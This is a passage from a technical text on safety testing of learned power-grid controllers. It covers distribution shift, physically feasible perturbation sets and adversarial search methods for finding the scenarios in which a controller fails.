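*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured several such shifts on one benchmark. PowerZooJax runs both the grid simulation and the training on a graphics processor, which makes large numbers of runs practical. Its five tasks range from bidding in an electricity market to managing a data centre's own small grid. Most come with training data, a routine test and one or more stress tests.

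In the transmission task, the controller decides every half hour which of 54 generators on the IEEE 118-bus grid run and how much each produces. The demand, wind and solar series come from Great Britain. The training data cover April to December 2025, and the routine test covers January to March 2026. Pan and colleagues label this test "in-distribution", although the training data include nothing from January to March. A certificate computed from this test would describe operation during only one winter quarter.

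The comparison covers four controllers. Plain PPO learned only to minimise cost. A variant called PPO-Lagrangian also received penalties for violations, and these penalties were adjusted automatically during training. "Merit order" is a fixed rule that switches on the cheapest generators first, and "all on" keeps every generator running. The table gives the share of half-hour steps with at least one overloaded line.

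| Controller | Routine test | Demand raised by 15% | Line limits cut by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.5% | 41.2% | 49.3% |
| Merit order | 12.4% | 16.8% | 33.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| All on | 3.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

None of these controllers would be acceptable on a real grid, but the same change in conditions affects them differently. With 15% more demand, the overload rate of plain PPO rises by a factor of 1.2 and that of the all-on rule by a factor of 2.2. With tighter line limits, the merit-order rate almost triples, while the all-on rate rises by less than half. A tester therefore can't correct a certificate for shift by multiplying every failure rate by the same safety factor, because the factor depends on the controller and on what has changed.

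Other kinds of violation can become less frequent in a stress test. Plain PPO left too little reserve capacity in 7.3% of steps in the routine test, but in 5.5% with tighter line limits. PPO-Lagrangian and the all-on rule had no reserve shortfall in any of the three tests.

The renewable stress tests were less severe than their names suggest. Pan and colleagues doubled the solar capacity on a 141-bus distribution feeder, which should raise the voltage. But the highest voltage stayed at the substation's 1.00 per unit, so the test never produced the overvoltage that makes solar power hard for a feeder to handle. Lowering wind output by 5% in the market task raised the learned bidders' profit by 10%, a result that provides no information about safety.

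The routine test on the same feeder was so easy that there were no voltage violations even without control, so a clean record in that test could have supported a certificate for a controller that contributed nothing. Violations were rare in the load stress test, occurring on average in 0.23 of the day's 48 steps with the learned controller and 0.93 without control. When Pan and colleagues narrowed the permitted band from 0.94–1.06 to 0.96–1.04 per unit, violations occurred in about 10% of steps with the learned controller and 18% without control.

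The benchmark's resource stress test for the data centre's small grid reduces the backup generator's capacity. The published results for this grid cover only routine conditions, so they don't show how the controllers perform with less backup power.

### Devices that behave differently from their models

Even a perfect record of past load and weather does not show how equipment will react to a fault, so the simulator uses device models to predict the reaction. Two disturbances in the United States, one in Texas and one in Virginia, show how inaccurate these models can be. Neither was a failure of an AI controller, but in both, equipment in power stations or data centres responded to a fault in ways that planners had not accounted for.

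On 4 June 2022, a failed lightning arrestor caused a short circuit near Odessa, Texas. Protection equipment removed the fault within three cycles of the alternating current (a twentieth of a second), as intended. According to Gravois's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update* (2022), the fault itself disconnected 542 megawatts of thermal generation. A plant in South Texas lost another 309 megawatts, and 14 solar sites lost 1,709 megawatts, although the fault had not cut them off from the grid. The total loss, 2,560 megawatts, was almost five times the direct loss. The frequency fell to 59.7 hertz, according to the *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America.

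A simulated N-1 test that removes only the faulted component and anything connected through it would have shown a loss of 542 megawatts. The actual loss was larger, and NERC's *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance* notes that a nearly identical disturbance had struck the same location just over a year before. *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* (2022), also from NERC, describes many of the causes as systemic and says that planning or connection studies should capture them. Slides from the regional body Texas RE (2022) list the follow-up work, which included updating the models of generators that had performed badly "to reflect actual performance", whether or not their owners had fixed the problem.

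In Virginia, the unexpected response came from the demand side. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line on 10 July 2024. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which produced six short faults in 82 seconds. The protection system cleared each fault properly. But many data centres in the area used a scheme that counts voltage disturbances and typically moves the site to backup power after three within a minute. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

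The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand in total. Frequency and voltage rose, though not to dangerous levels, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage. Grid operators had not anticipated the loss, because planning had traditionally covered the sudden loss of large generators but not of comparable amounts of demand.

This sequence would be hard to find in a sampled test. If the tester draws line outages independently, six faults on the same line within 82 seconds will almost never occur. If the scenario specifies load as a fixed series, the load cannot respond to the third fault. The tester would need a load model whose response depends on previous faults, and would have to know that the counting scheme exists.

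A larger event followed in the same region on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, the failure of one 230-kilovolt line led data centres to drop 2,970 megawatts of load. The resulting high voltage then made a second group disconnect, bringing the total loss to about 3,800 megawatts. This time, a single fault that the protection system cleared normally was enough to set off the disconnections. A model that treats each data centre separately would have missed the second wave, because it depended on the first.

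SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*, a news report on a May 2026 NERC alert, covers a survey of 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load. Modelling tools could not predict how the facilities behind 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance. New rules may change that behaviour again. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. PJM expects NERC's standards to include, in 2027, minimum requirements for staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances. If data centres adjust their equipment to comply, a load model fitted to the events of 2024 or 2026 will be out of date, and so will any certificate that relied on it.

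### Shift that the controller causes

A new controller can also cause controller-induced shift, in which its actions move the grid to operating points that are absent from past data. In the routine test by Pan and colleagues, lines were overloaded in 12% of steps under the merit-order rule and in 36% under plain PPO, with the same demand, wind and solar series. A tester who had only the merit-order records might therefore have underestimated the PPO controller's overload rate. During training, that controller had found cheaper ways to run the generators, and its overload rate rose as its costs fell.

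A closed-loop test catches this part of the problem because the simulator computes the grid conditions that the controller's actions produce. The simulator's accuracy under those conditions is less certain. Papadopoulos and colleagues let their controller set generator voltages anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, and they model every load as a constant admittance, so its power consumption grows with the square of the voltage. At 1.05 per unit, such a load draws 10% more power than at 1.00. Many electronic devices instead draw nearly the same power at either voltage. If past operation stayed close to 1.00, records would be of little use in telling the two load models apart. A controller that usually chose 1.05 would operate the grid where the models differ most.

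Wrong device settings can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose an inverter on the feeder is wrongly set to disconnect at 1.045 per unit, while its model has it disconnect at 1.10. The error had no effect under an old rule that kept the voltage below 1.03. A learned controller that raises the voltage to reduce losses could make the inverter disconnect on the first sunny day.

The controller can also invalidate the scenarios, even though a test treats them as outside conditions:

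- Recorded solar output includes any curtailment by the previous controller. If the old rule cut output on the sunniest days, the archive understates how much the panels can produce, and a test that replays it starts from output that is too low.

- The test fixes outages in advance. In operation, a controller that runs lines closer to their limits may cause more of them.

- A test of one battery controller can treat the electricity price as given. If thousands of customers install the same controller, their combined charging changes that price.

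More historical data does not solve this, because the new operating points appear in the records only once the controller is in use. The tester can simulate them in advance, but has no measurements of them from the same grid to check the simulation against.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, though not a failure of an AI controller, shows that corrective actions can create the conditions for a failure. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues' summary of the official expert panel's 2026 report, operators had acted to calm poorly damped oscillations, which are swings in the grid that fade too slowly. Those actions appear to have interacted badly with the grid's operating point and contributed to a fast rise in voltage. Generators across the peninsula then disconnected one after another, and continental Spain and Portugal lost power. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that even an established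 procedure can do harm if it doesn't account for the grid's state at the time.

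## Which perturbations of load, renewables and devices are physically possible

A tester usually can't predict how operating conditions will differ from the calibration distribution, but can still check how the controller performs when each sampled scenario changes somewhat. This test needs a perturbation set, the stated range of changes it covers, such as load within 5% of its sampled value. If the set is too narrow, the test misses conditions that will occur on the feeder. If it includes physically impossible changes, the test produces failures that engineers don't need to fix.

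### Changing the grid or changing the measurement

A sample-space attack is a search for a harmful change to the scenario itself, which affects the simulated grid directly. An observation attack changes only the controller's measurements, not the state of the grid. "Attack" is the usual machine-learning term for a deliberate search for harmful inputs, and it does not imply an intruder. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, use the term for changes in load and remark that fluctuations in renewable output are not literal attacks but challenge a grid's reliability in a similar way.

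The same 5% change in load can be harmless in one kind of test and cause a violation in the other. For example, in one midday hour the feeder has a solar output of 1.8 and a load of 1.0 per unit. It exports 0.8, and without control the far-end voltage would be 1.02 + 0.04 × 0.8 = 1.052, above the limit of 1.05. Suppose the controller reads the load and the solar output, but not the far-end voltage, and has learned to bring that voltage down to 1.049 by absorbing reactive power. The solar output takes up most of the inverters' capacity, so they can absorb at most 0.1.

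| Change | Actual load | Load reading | Reactive power absorbed | Far-end voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 1.049 |
| Load falls by 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.100 | 1.051 |
| Only the reading falls by 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.100 | 1.049 |
| Load rises by 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.033 | 1.049 |
| Only the reading rises by 5% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.033 | 1.051 |

When the load falls, the feeder exports more, and the controller would have to absorb 0.167 to keep the voltage within the limit. The inverters can absorb only 0.1, so the voltage exceeds it. When the load reading rises but the load itself does not, the controller underestimates the export and absorbs too little. More inverter capacity would help against the real fall in load, and a voltage meter at the far end would help against the false reading.

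*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formally defines the observation attack. An adversary ν shows the controller ν(s) instead of the true state s. The controller chooses its action based on ν(s), but the environment still evolves from s. In a sample-space attack, the tester changes the scenario ω to ω′, the simulator computes the resulting states, and the controller receives correct measurements of them.

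The term "sample-space attack" has no settled definition, so the one above is used here. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts observation attacks with "dynamics" attacks, which include drawing the environment's parameters from an uncertainty set, typically once per run. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) separates the feature space, which holds the numbers a model receives, from the problem space, which holds the objects behind them, such as programs or PDF files. A grid scenario is a problem-space object. But *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) uses "feature space" for stylistic properties of an image, such as vivid or pale colours, so readers have to check what each work changes.

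A tester could also overwrite the grid's state in the middle of a run. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, treats this as a separate category from perturbed actions and perturbed transitions. According to *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), the new state may be valid but impossible to reach from the starting conditions. For example, a battery can be 80% full or 20% full, but it cannot go from one to the other in a minute. Changing only the outside conditions avoids this problem, because the simulator then calculates the battery's charge step by step.

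A real change to the grid can also change the correct answer. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but a 1% change may make a safe operating point unsafe, so a neural network that changes its classification may be right. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) therefore recomputes the true classification of 400 operating points on the IEEE 14-bus system to find where the neural network is wrong. For a controller, the equivalent is to repeat the whole closed-loop run with the changed scenario and recompute the safety score.

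### Why a norm ball fits badly

Research on image classifiers usually limits the size of a perturbation to keep people from noticing it. The permitted changes form a norm ball, for example all changes that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Some work on power systems uses the same criterion. *QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) bounds the norm of changes to a voltage-stability classifier's input so that they remain imperceptible.

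A norm ball around a feeder scenario includes many changes that cannot happen. Suppose the feeder has 20 loads and 20 solar sites, and the scenario gives a value for each every five minutes. A one-day scenario then has 11,520 values, and the ball allows each one to change independently by up to 5% of the site's rating.

- At midnight, every solar site may produce 5% of its rating.

- At noon, one roof may produce 5% more than in the sampled scenario and the roof next door 5% less, and five minutes later the two may swap.

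- If the ball also covers the power flowing in from the substation, the loads can rise while the inflow stays the same. The numbers then no longer balance, and no state of the grid corresponds to them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, trace these problems to differences between images and grid data. Pixels all have the same meaning, share one fixed range and can change abruptly between frames. Power variables have different meanings, depend on each other through physical laws, change slowly, and have ranges that vary with the operating condition.

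The ball also excludes some physically possible changes. A cloud can cut a rooftop solar system's output by more than half within minutes, far beyond a 5% limit. Enlarging the ball to 60% would include this drop, but it would also allow the system to produce 60% of its rated output at midnight.

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) also separates feasible perturbations from infeasible ones. It perturbs a detector's inputs within a norm ball and describes the results as stress bounds, because the changes are not feasible on a real grid. Its "physics-feasible" perturbations recompute the measurements through a power-flow model, so every case is a valid operating point of that model. A point that is valid in the linear DC model may still violate the full AC equations. A physically feasible perturbation also differs from a sample-space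 attack, because false readings can be consistent with a state that the grid is not in.

A perturbation can be physically consistent even if it changes only one or two inputs. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, tested a neural network that approximates the power-flow calculation on a 14-bus grid. An optimisation program searched for cases in which the network predicted a voltage of at least 0.94 per unit, the lower limit, while the full AC calculation gave 0.90 or less. It found such cases in 64 of 90 attempts, and most of them required changing at most two inputs. In one case, moving the voltage at a single bus by 0.04 per unit was enough. Parker recomputed the rest of the grid's state each time, which avoids Zhang and colleagues' objection that a variable perturbed on its own no longer fits the others.

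### A perturbation set for the feeder

A tester can describe the changes by their causes instead of altering each number separately. The following set for the feeder has six parameters, whose ranges are illustrative rather than measured.

| Parameter | What it changes | Range | Value for no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load scale a | Multiplies every load | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1 |
| Solar scale b | Multiplies the available solar power at every site | 0.90 to 1.05 | 1 |
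| Cloud time t₀ | When the edge of a cloud reaches the first site | 10:00 to 15:00 | Any, if m is 0 |
| Cloud steepness m | How fast solar power falls and later recovers, as a share of its clear-sky value | 0 to 20% per minute | 0 |
| Response delay h | Extra time before the inverters carry out a new set-point | 0 to 10 seconds | 0 |
| Lost capability c | Share of the inverters' reactive capability that is missing | 0 to 20% | 0 |

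If Lᵢ(t) is the sampled load and Gᵢ(t) the sampled solar power at site i, the changed scenario contains

load = a · Lᵢ(t)

available solar power = b · Gᵢ(t) · g(t − t₀ − dᵢ)

The function g describes the cloud. It starts at 1, falls to 0.4 at the rate m, stays there for ten minutes and returns to 1 at the same rate. The lag dᵢ is the time the cloud's edge takes to travel from the first site to site i. If the cloud moves at 10 metres per second, a roof 600 metres further on falls into shade one minute later. Solar output at midnight is zero for every choice of parameters because Gᵢ(t) is zero then.

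The remaining two parameters change the devices. An inverter with capacity S that delivers active power P can absorb or inject reactive power up to

(1 − c) · √(S² − P²)

and it reacts h seconds late.

Small changes that are harmless separately can together violate a voltage limit. In the midday hour described above, a 2% fall in load raises the far-end voltage to 1.0498, and a 20% loss of reactive capability raises it to 1.0496, both within the limit. Together they raise it to 1.0504, which exceeds the limit. A tester who varies one parameter at a time would miss this violation.

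The delay matters most when the cloud moves away. At 20% per minute, solar output rises by 0.06 per unit in ten seconds, which raises the far-end voltage by 0.0024. If the inverters are still following the set-point from ten seconds earlier, the voltage briefly reaches 1.0514. To detect this peak, the tester needs time steps of about a second around the cloud's passage. The voltage limit also needs a precise definition, because a rule based on ten-minute averages would not count such a short excursion.

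Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested learned controllers for distribution grids with both kinds of perturbation. The observation tests altered the controller's input through noise or deliberate manipulation and left the actual load and solar output unchanged. Other tests changed the load and solar series, with load surges, lost solar output, evening ramps and passing clouds of random timing and size. These scenarios have 24 hourly steps, which are short enough to represent a load surge but too long to represent a cloud that passes in minutes.

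### Constraints that keep a scenario possible

Parameters rule out some impossible scenarios but not all. Every changed scenario has to satisfy the power balance, which the simulator enforces by solving the power flow again. On a feeder, the substation supplies or absorbs the difference. On a transmission grid, particular generators have to cover it. If the load on a 1,000-megawatt grid rises by 5%, generators have to produce another 50 megawatts. Many simulators assign all of it to one "slack" generator. If that generator has only 30 megawatts to spare, the equations still have a solution but the scenario is impossible. The tester therefore has to state how generators share the change. Chevalier and Wheeler mention two simple rules, splitting it equally or in proportion to current output.

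Equipment ratings impose further limits. In the midday hour, the inverters deliver 1.8 of active power and can absorb 0.1 of reactive power, so their capacity S is about 1.803. A solar scale of 1.05 would raise the available power to 1.89, but the simulator has to cap the inverters' output at 1.803, which leaves no capacity for reactive power. A tester who scaled the solar output and left the reactive limit at 0.1 would be simulating inverters that exceed their capacity. Ratings also matter for proofs. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) makes inverter capacity one of the conditions of its safety theorem.

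Zhang builds such limits into the scenarios. The solar output at a site is its rated power times a factor computed from weather records:

factor = (irradiance / 1000) · [1 − 0.004 · (temperature − 25)], limited to between 0 and 1

Irradiance is in watts per square metre and temperature in degrees Celsius. The factor is 0.77 at 800 watts per square metre and 35 degrees, and zero at night. When Zhang substitutes load curves from London smart meters, each bus keeps its original ratio of reactive to active power, so reactive load rises in proportion to active load. The feeder model above needs the same rule if its loads draw reactive power.

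Correlation in space and time limits the scenarios further. Scaling load by the same factor at every site represents a common cause such as a hot day, and a moving cloud makes neighbouring roofs lose output one after another. Ramp limits rule out sudden jumps in output from slow equipment such as conventional generators. Solar panels have no inertia, so their ramp limits have to come from the weather at the site.

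Standards for connecting devices to the grid set limits on how the devices should behave. In North America, IEEE 1547 covers the reactive capability and response times of inverters on distribution feeders, and a tester can use the slowest permitted response as the maximum delay. But a perturbation set restricted to correct behaviour would have excluded the loss of solar output at Odessa. The parameter for lost capability covers such cases, and its range has to come from records of device failures.

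Adding a constraint does not always make the set smaller. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of security-assessment networks in which power balance affected the region of safe perturbations at some operating points, but made no difference once the limits on generation and load applied.

### How large the ranges should be

The limit on a perturbation's size is called the budget, and testers often set it to a round number. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) varies load profiles on a 123-bus feeder between 80% and 120% of their original values. Such a range is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how often the load falls outside it.

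Historical percentiles base the perturbation range on recorded data. With three years of daily records, the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile leaves out about 11 days at each end. However, if the calibration distribution already contains mild and extreme days, applying the full historical range to each of them counts the same variation twice and makes an extreme day more extreme than any on record. Separate percentiles for each quantity also don't show which values occur together. If six quantities vary independently, only 89% of days have all six within their central 98% ranges, while the corners of the perturbation set combine extremes that may never occur together.

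When a scenario starts from a forecast, forecast errors are a suitable basis for the perturbation set. The errors have to come from forecasts for the feeder itself, because errors on different feeders partly cancel in a regional total. If 100 equal feeders have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5% each, the standard deviation for the whole region is only 0.5%, so a perturbation budget taken from regional data would be ten times too small for a single feeder.

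A fitted probability model can take correlation into account. Suppose the deviations at two neighbouring solar sites have a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 10% each. A separate range of ±10% for each site would allow one to rise by 10% while the other falls by 10%. Under a joint normal distribution, that combination is about 13,000 times less likely than both rising by 10%. A budget that admits only the most likely 95% of deviations includes the joint rise and excludes the opposite movements. But the boundary depends on the tails of the fitted distribution, where there are few data, so a normal distribution fitted to ordinary days may exclude a storm that does occur.

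Meter accuracy is a suitable budget only for observation attacks, because it does not limit how far the load itself can change. In the midday example, the load reading would have to be more than 2.5% too high to push the voltage over the limit, so a meter accurate to within 1% would not cause a violation.

A plausible range may still be too narrow for a safety test. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), a study of neural networks that stand in for a nuclear plant simulation, restricts altered inputs to within one standard deviation of the mean and checks that this range lies within the plant's operating envelope. Every altered value is therefore realistic, but if an input is normally distributed, the range excludes 32% of its ordinary values.

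At the other extreme, a budget can be so large that no controller could succeed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* raises this concern for training, where overly strong attacks leave the controller nothing to learn from. In a test, such attacks cause failures that are not the controller's fault. Chevalier and Wheeler calculate the smallest change in load, in Euclidean norm, that makes it impossible for a grid to serve all demand within its limits. They use the DC approximation and assume a fixed set of running generators. In that model, an acceptable dispatch exists for any smaller change. One may or may not exist for a larger change, so the tester has to check each case.

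The 5% fall in load on the feeder is one of these cases. The inverters were already absorbing all the reactive power they could, so no reactive set-point would have prevented the violation. But reducing the solar output from 1.80 to 1.79 would have freed enough capacity to absorb 0.21 of reactive power and brought the voltage down to 1.047. The violation therefore counts against the controller only if it is allowed to curtail solar output.

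### What a small set gains and loses

With six parameters, a tester can report a failure in one sentence, such as "load 2% lower and a fifth of the reactive capability missing". An engineer can judge whether this could happen, dispute the range of a single parameter, and look for a remedy. It is hard to identify the cause of a failure described by 11,520 separate changes. A search over six parameters also takes much less computation.

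However, the test covers only changes of the chosen form. The load scale can raise or lower the evening peak, but cannot move it an hour later or remove one large customer. The cloud has a single straight edge, whereas Zhang describes a combinatorial explosion of uneven shading patterns across distributed solar panels. Parker fixed all loads at their given values and expects that varying the loads and line parameters would probably reveal larger errors.

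Adding parameters can cover some of these gaps. A shift in the time of the evening peak needs one extra number, and a factor for each neighbourhood would let loads differ across the feeder. Incidents suggest other parameters, such as the number of voltage dips within a minute, which triggered the loss of data-centre load in Virginia.

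## How a search finds the scenario in which a controller fails

The feeder's six-parameter perturbation set contains infinitely many versions of each sampled day. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter would take a million runs for each sampled day, or more than eleven days of computing at one second per run. A search needs far fewer runs because it uses the results so far to choose what to simulate next.

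### The maximisation problem

Let ω be a sampled scenario, Θ the perturbation set, and θ one choice of the six parameters from that set. The tester runs the frozen controller through the changed scenario ω(θ) and computes the safety score S. The task is to

maximise S(ω(θ)) over all θ in Θ

If the maximum is positive, at least one permitted change makes the controller violate a limit. The controller's weights stay fixed, but its actions change with the scenario because the test runs in closed loop.

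The safety score guides the search better than a pass or fail result, because the search can look for failures near the runs that came closest to one. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe the same approach with the opposite sign, so that a negative number means a violation. They warn that such scores can have kinks and that quantities with large numerical values can dominate them. How the tester scales voltage against line loading therefore affects where the search looks.

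The controller's reward is a poor substitute for the safety score. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* compares two observation attacks on the same controller. One lowered the average reward more, but the other caused substantially more voltage violations, so a tester who ranked the attacks by lost reward would have picked the less dangerous one.

The highest-scoring version of a day may combine extremes that almost never occur together, so a milder but far more likely failure can be more useful to find. Corso and colleagues therefore treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task. Given a probability model p(θ), the tester maximises p(θ) among all θ with a positive score.

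### Gradient ascent through the simulator

The gradient of the score measures how much the score changes when each parameter changes slightly. Projected gradient ascent moves the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest. If a step takes a parameter outside its range, the projection moves it back to the nearest permitted value. The following pseudocode assumes that the tester has rescaled all parameters to comparable ranges.

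```
input: frozen controller, sampled scenario ω, perturbation set Θ,
       step size γ, number of steps K, number of restarts M

best ← −∞
repeat M times:
    θ ← random point in Θ
    repeat K times:
        trajectory ← simulate(controller, ω(θ))
        S ← safety score of trajectory
        if S > best:
            best ← S;  θ_best ← θ
        θ ← project(θ + γ · gradient of S with respect to θ, onto Θ)

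rerun ω(θ_best) in the most detailed simulator available
return θ_best and the score from that rerun
```

The gradient has to pass from the score back through the power flow and the neural network to θ. *Differentiable Power-Flow Optimization* (2026) makes this possible by building the AC power-flow calculation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library that computes derivatives automatically. A conventional solver can also supply the derivative. If g(θ, z) = 0 are the power-flow equations and z is their solution, the implicit function theorem gives

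dz/dθ = −(∂g/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂θ

This adds little computation because a Newton solver has already factorised the matrix to be inverted, as Donti, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2021).

In the feeder's midday hour, the controller brings the far-end voltage down to 1.049 per unit, and the inverters are already absorbing all the reactive power they can. Suppose the search varies only the load scale and the lost reactive capability, and starts with the load 1% below its sampled value, where the voltage is 1.0494. Lowering the load by another percentage point raises the voltage by 0.0004, and losing 1% of the reactive capability raises it by 0.00003, so the search moves toward lower load and less capability. It ends with the load 5% below its sampled value and a fifth of the capability lost. The voltage there is 1.0516 and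 the score is 0.032, which is a violation.

Now suppose the search starts with the load 3% above its sampled value. The inverters have spare capacity, so the controller cancels any small change by absorbing slightly more or less. The voltage stays at 1.049, the gradient is zero, and the search stays at its starting point. It returns a score of −0.02, although the perturbation set contains a failure.

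Discrete events also cause trouble. A relay either trips or doesn't, so the score jumps at the threshold, and the gradient on either side doesn't reflect the jump. The method also needs the controller's weights, which an outside vendor may not disclose.

### Search without gradients

Black-box search needs only the score of each run, so it works with a vendor's sealed controller and with simulators that include relays and switching.

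An evolution strategy starts with a probability distribution over θ. In each round, the tester draws perhaps 20 parameter choices, simulates them, and shifts the distribution toward those with the highest scores. A common version, CMA-ES, also changes the distribution's shape, so if low load and lost capability raise the score together, later draws combine them more often.

Bayesian optimisation is better suited to slow simulations. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all scores so far. For any untested θ, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The tester next simulates a θ whose predicted score is high or very uncertain, then refits the model with the new result. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) uses this method and lists simulated annealing and ant-colony optimisation among the alternatives.

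Bayesian optimisation can still take a lot of computation. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reduces the computation by choosing for each run between simulators with different levels of detail. On the feeder, a day takes 288 steps at five-minute resolution and 86,400 at one-second resolution, so most runs could use the coarse version. But the coarse version can't show the brief overvoltage that occurs when a cloud moves away and the inverters respond ten seconds late. A search that relied too much on the coarse version would therefore score the delay as harmless.

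A Gaussian process usually assumes that the score varies smoothly with θ. The feeder's score is the largest value over all locations and times, so it has a kink wherever the worst location changes from one bus to another. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018) criticises earlier work for ignoring such structure and works with the separate safety constraints instead.

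A large number of parameters can also hinder the search. *BEACON* (2024), which combines Bayesian optimisation with CMA-ES, reports that high-dimensional search spaces often limit this kind of testing. The feeder has only six parameters, which keeps the search manageable.

### An adversary that acts at every time step

Some failures depend on timing, for example when a line fails just after the controller moves power onto its neighbour. Suppose a grid has 20 lines and the simulator divides the day into five-minute steps. There are 5,760 ways to lose one line for the rest of the day, and a tester can simulate all of them. There are almost 16 million ways to lose two lines, each at any step.

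A trained adversary chooses its disturbances during the run. It is typically a second neural network that learns to raise the safety score through reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), the opponent receives the same observation as the controller at every step and either disconnects a line or does nothing. That opponent was meant to help train a controller, whereas in a safety test the controller stays frozen and only the adversary learns.

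The adversary needs limits, such as a maximum number of outages and realistic ramp rates. Otherwise it can disconnect the whole grid. Adaptive stress testing, which *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes, also accounts for the probability of each disturbance and searches for the most likely failure.

Training an adversary takes many runs and can go wrong in several ways. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems for programs that generate driving scenarios, and they can also arise on a grid. The adversary may exploit errors in the simulator or keep producing one narrow kind of failure. It also learns little when the controller rarely fails, because it gets almost no feedback, or when the controller nearly always fails, because the feedback hardly distinguishes one scenario from another.

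Once a failure has occurred, the tester can record the adversary's disturbances and replay them as a fixed scenario without running the adversary again. In a deterministic simulator, the failure recurs exactly.

### Writing the controller and the grid as constraints

The tester can also give the equations directly to an optimisation solver. The unknowns are the scenario, the controller's outputs, and the voltages and flows on the grid. The constraints require the outputs to match those of the trained network and the voltages and flows to satisfy the power-flow equations.

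If someone can respond to the controller's action, the problem becomes bilevel, with one optimisation nested inside another. For example, after a bad switching decision, an operator can redispatch generators to reduce the load shed (the demand left without power). The outer problem is then to find the scenario that maximises the load shed, and the inner problem is to find the redispatch that minimises it. The test therefore measures only the harm that remains after the best response.

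Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, applied this method to neural networks that decide which lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. A line in service can start a fire, but switching it off may leave customers without power. Solving the switching problem exactly on a 118-bus grid takes more than 15 hours, and operators have less than a day to decide. Their search for the worst case works as follows:

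1. They replace the AC equations in the inner problem with a convex relaxation, an easier problem that allows every valid solution and some invalid ones.

2. They replace the inner minimisation with its dual, a maximisation that has the same optimal value. The two nested problems then merge into a single maximisation.

3. The solver IPOPT looks for a local maximum. The network gives each line a probability of staying in service, and at this stage the model treats that probability as a partly connected line.

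4. They round each line to on or off and solve the full AC redispatch for the scenario found.

The maximum in step 3 is a lower bound on the true worst case. The relaxation gives the operator more options than really exist, which understates the load shed, and a local solver may miss a worse scenario.

Chevalier and colleagues trained four networks of different sizes for each of three grids. The largest had 9.64 million parameters, although they mention more than 10 million in the abstract. Each active and reactive load could vary by 25% in either direction, and the wildfire risks and the weight given to them could also vary. For comparison, they drew 100 random scenarios from the same ranges for each network. The table compares load shed after the full AC redispatch, as the ratio of the value in the scenario found by the search to the highest value among the random scenarios.

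| Grid | 32 neurons per layer | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 1.45 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 24 buses | 3.60 | 3.21 | 3.06 | 2.60 |
| 118 buses | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 1.42 |

In all 12 comparisons, the search found more load shedding than the 100 random scenarios did, by between 15% and 260%. Each search took 1 to 31 seconds, and a redispatch was typically about a hundred times faster, so the random scenarios took roughly as much computing time as the search. But 100 random draws are a modest baseline, because they have a 37% chance of including nothing from the worst 1% of the set.

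Chevalier and colleagues also solved the relaxed redispatch with the rounded lines, which gives a lower bound on the load shed in that scenario. The full AC result exceeded this bound by at most about 3%, so poor redispatch explains little of the load shedding.

It is less clear whether the worst scenario could occur. On the 14-bus grid, the search pushed most active loads to their upper limits and most reactive loads to their lower limits. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that low reactive load leads the controller to switch off more lines. But raising active load by 25% while lowering reactive load by 25% cuts the ratio of reactive to active load by 40%. On many real feeders, the two rise and fall together. A perturbation set that kept the ratio fixed would exclude this scenario.

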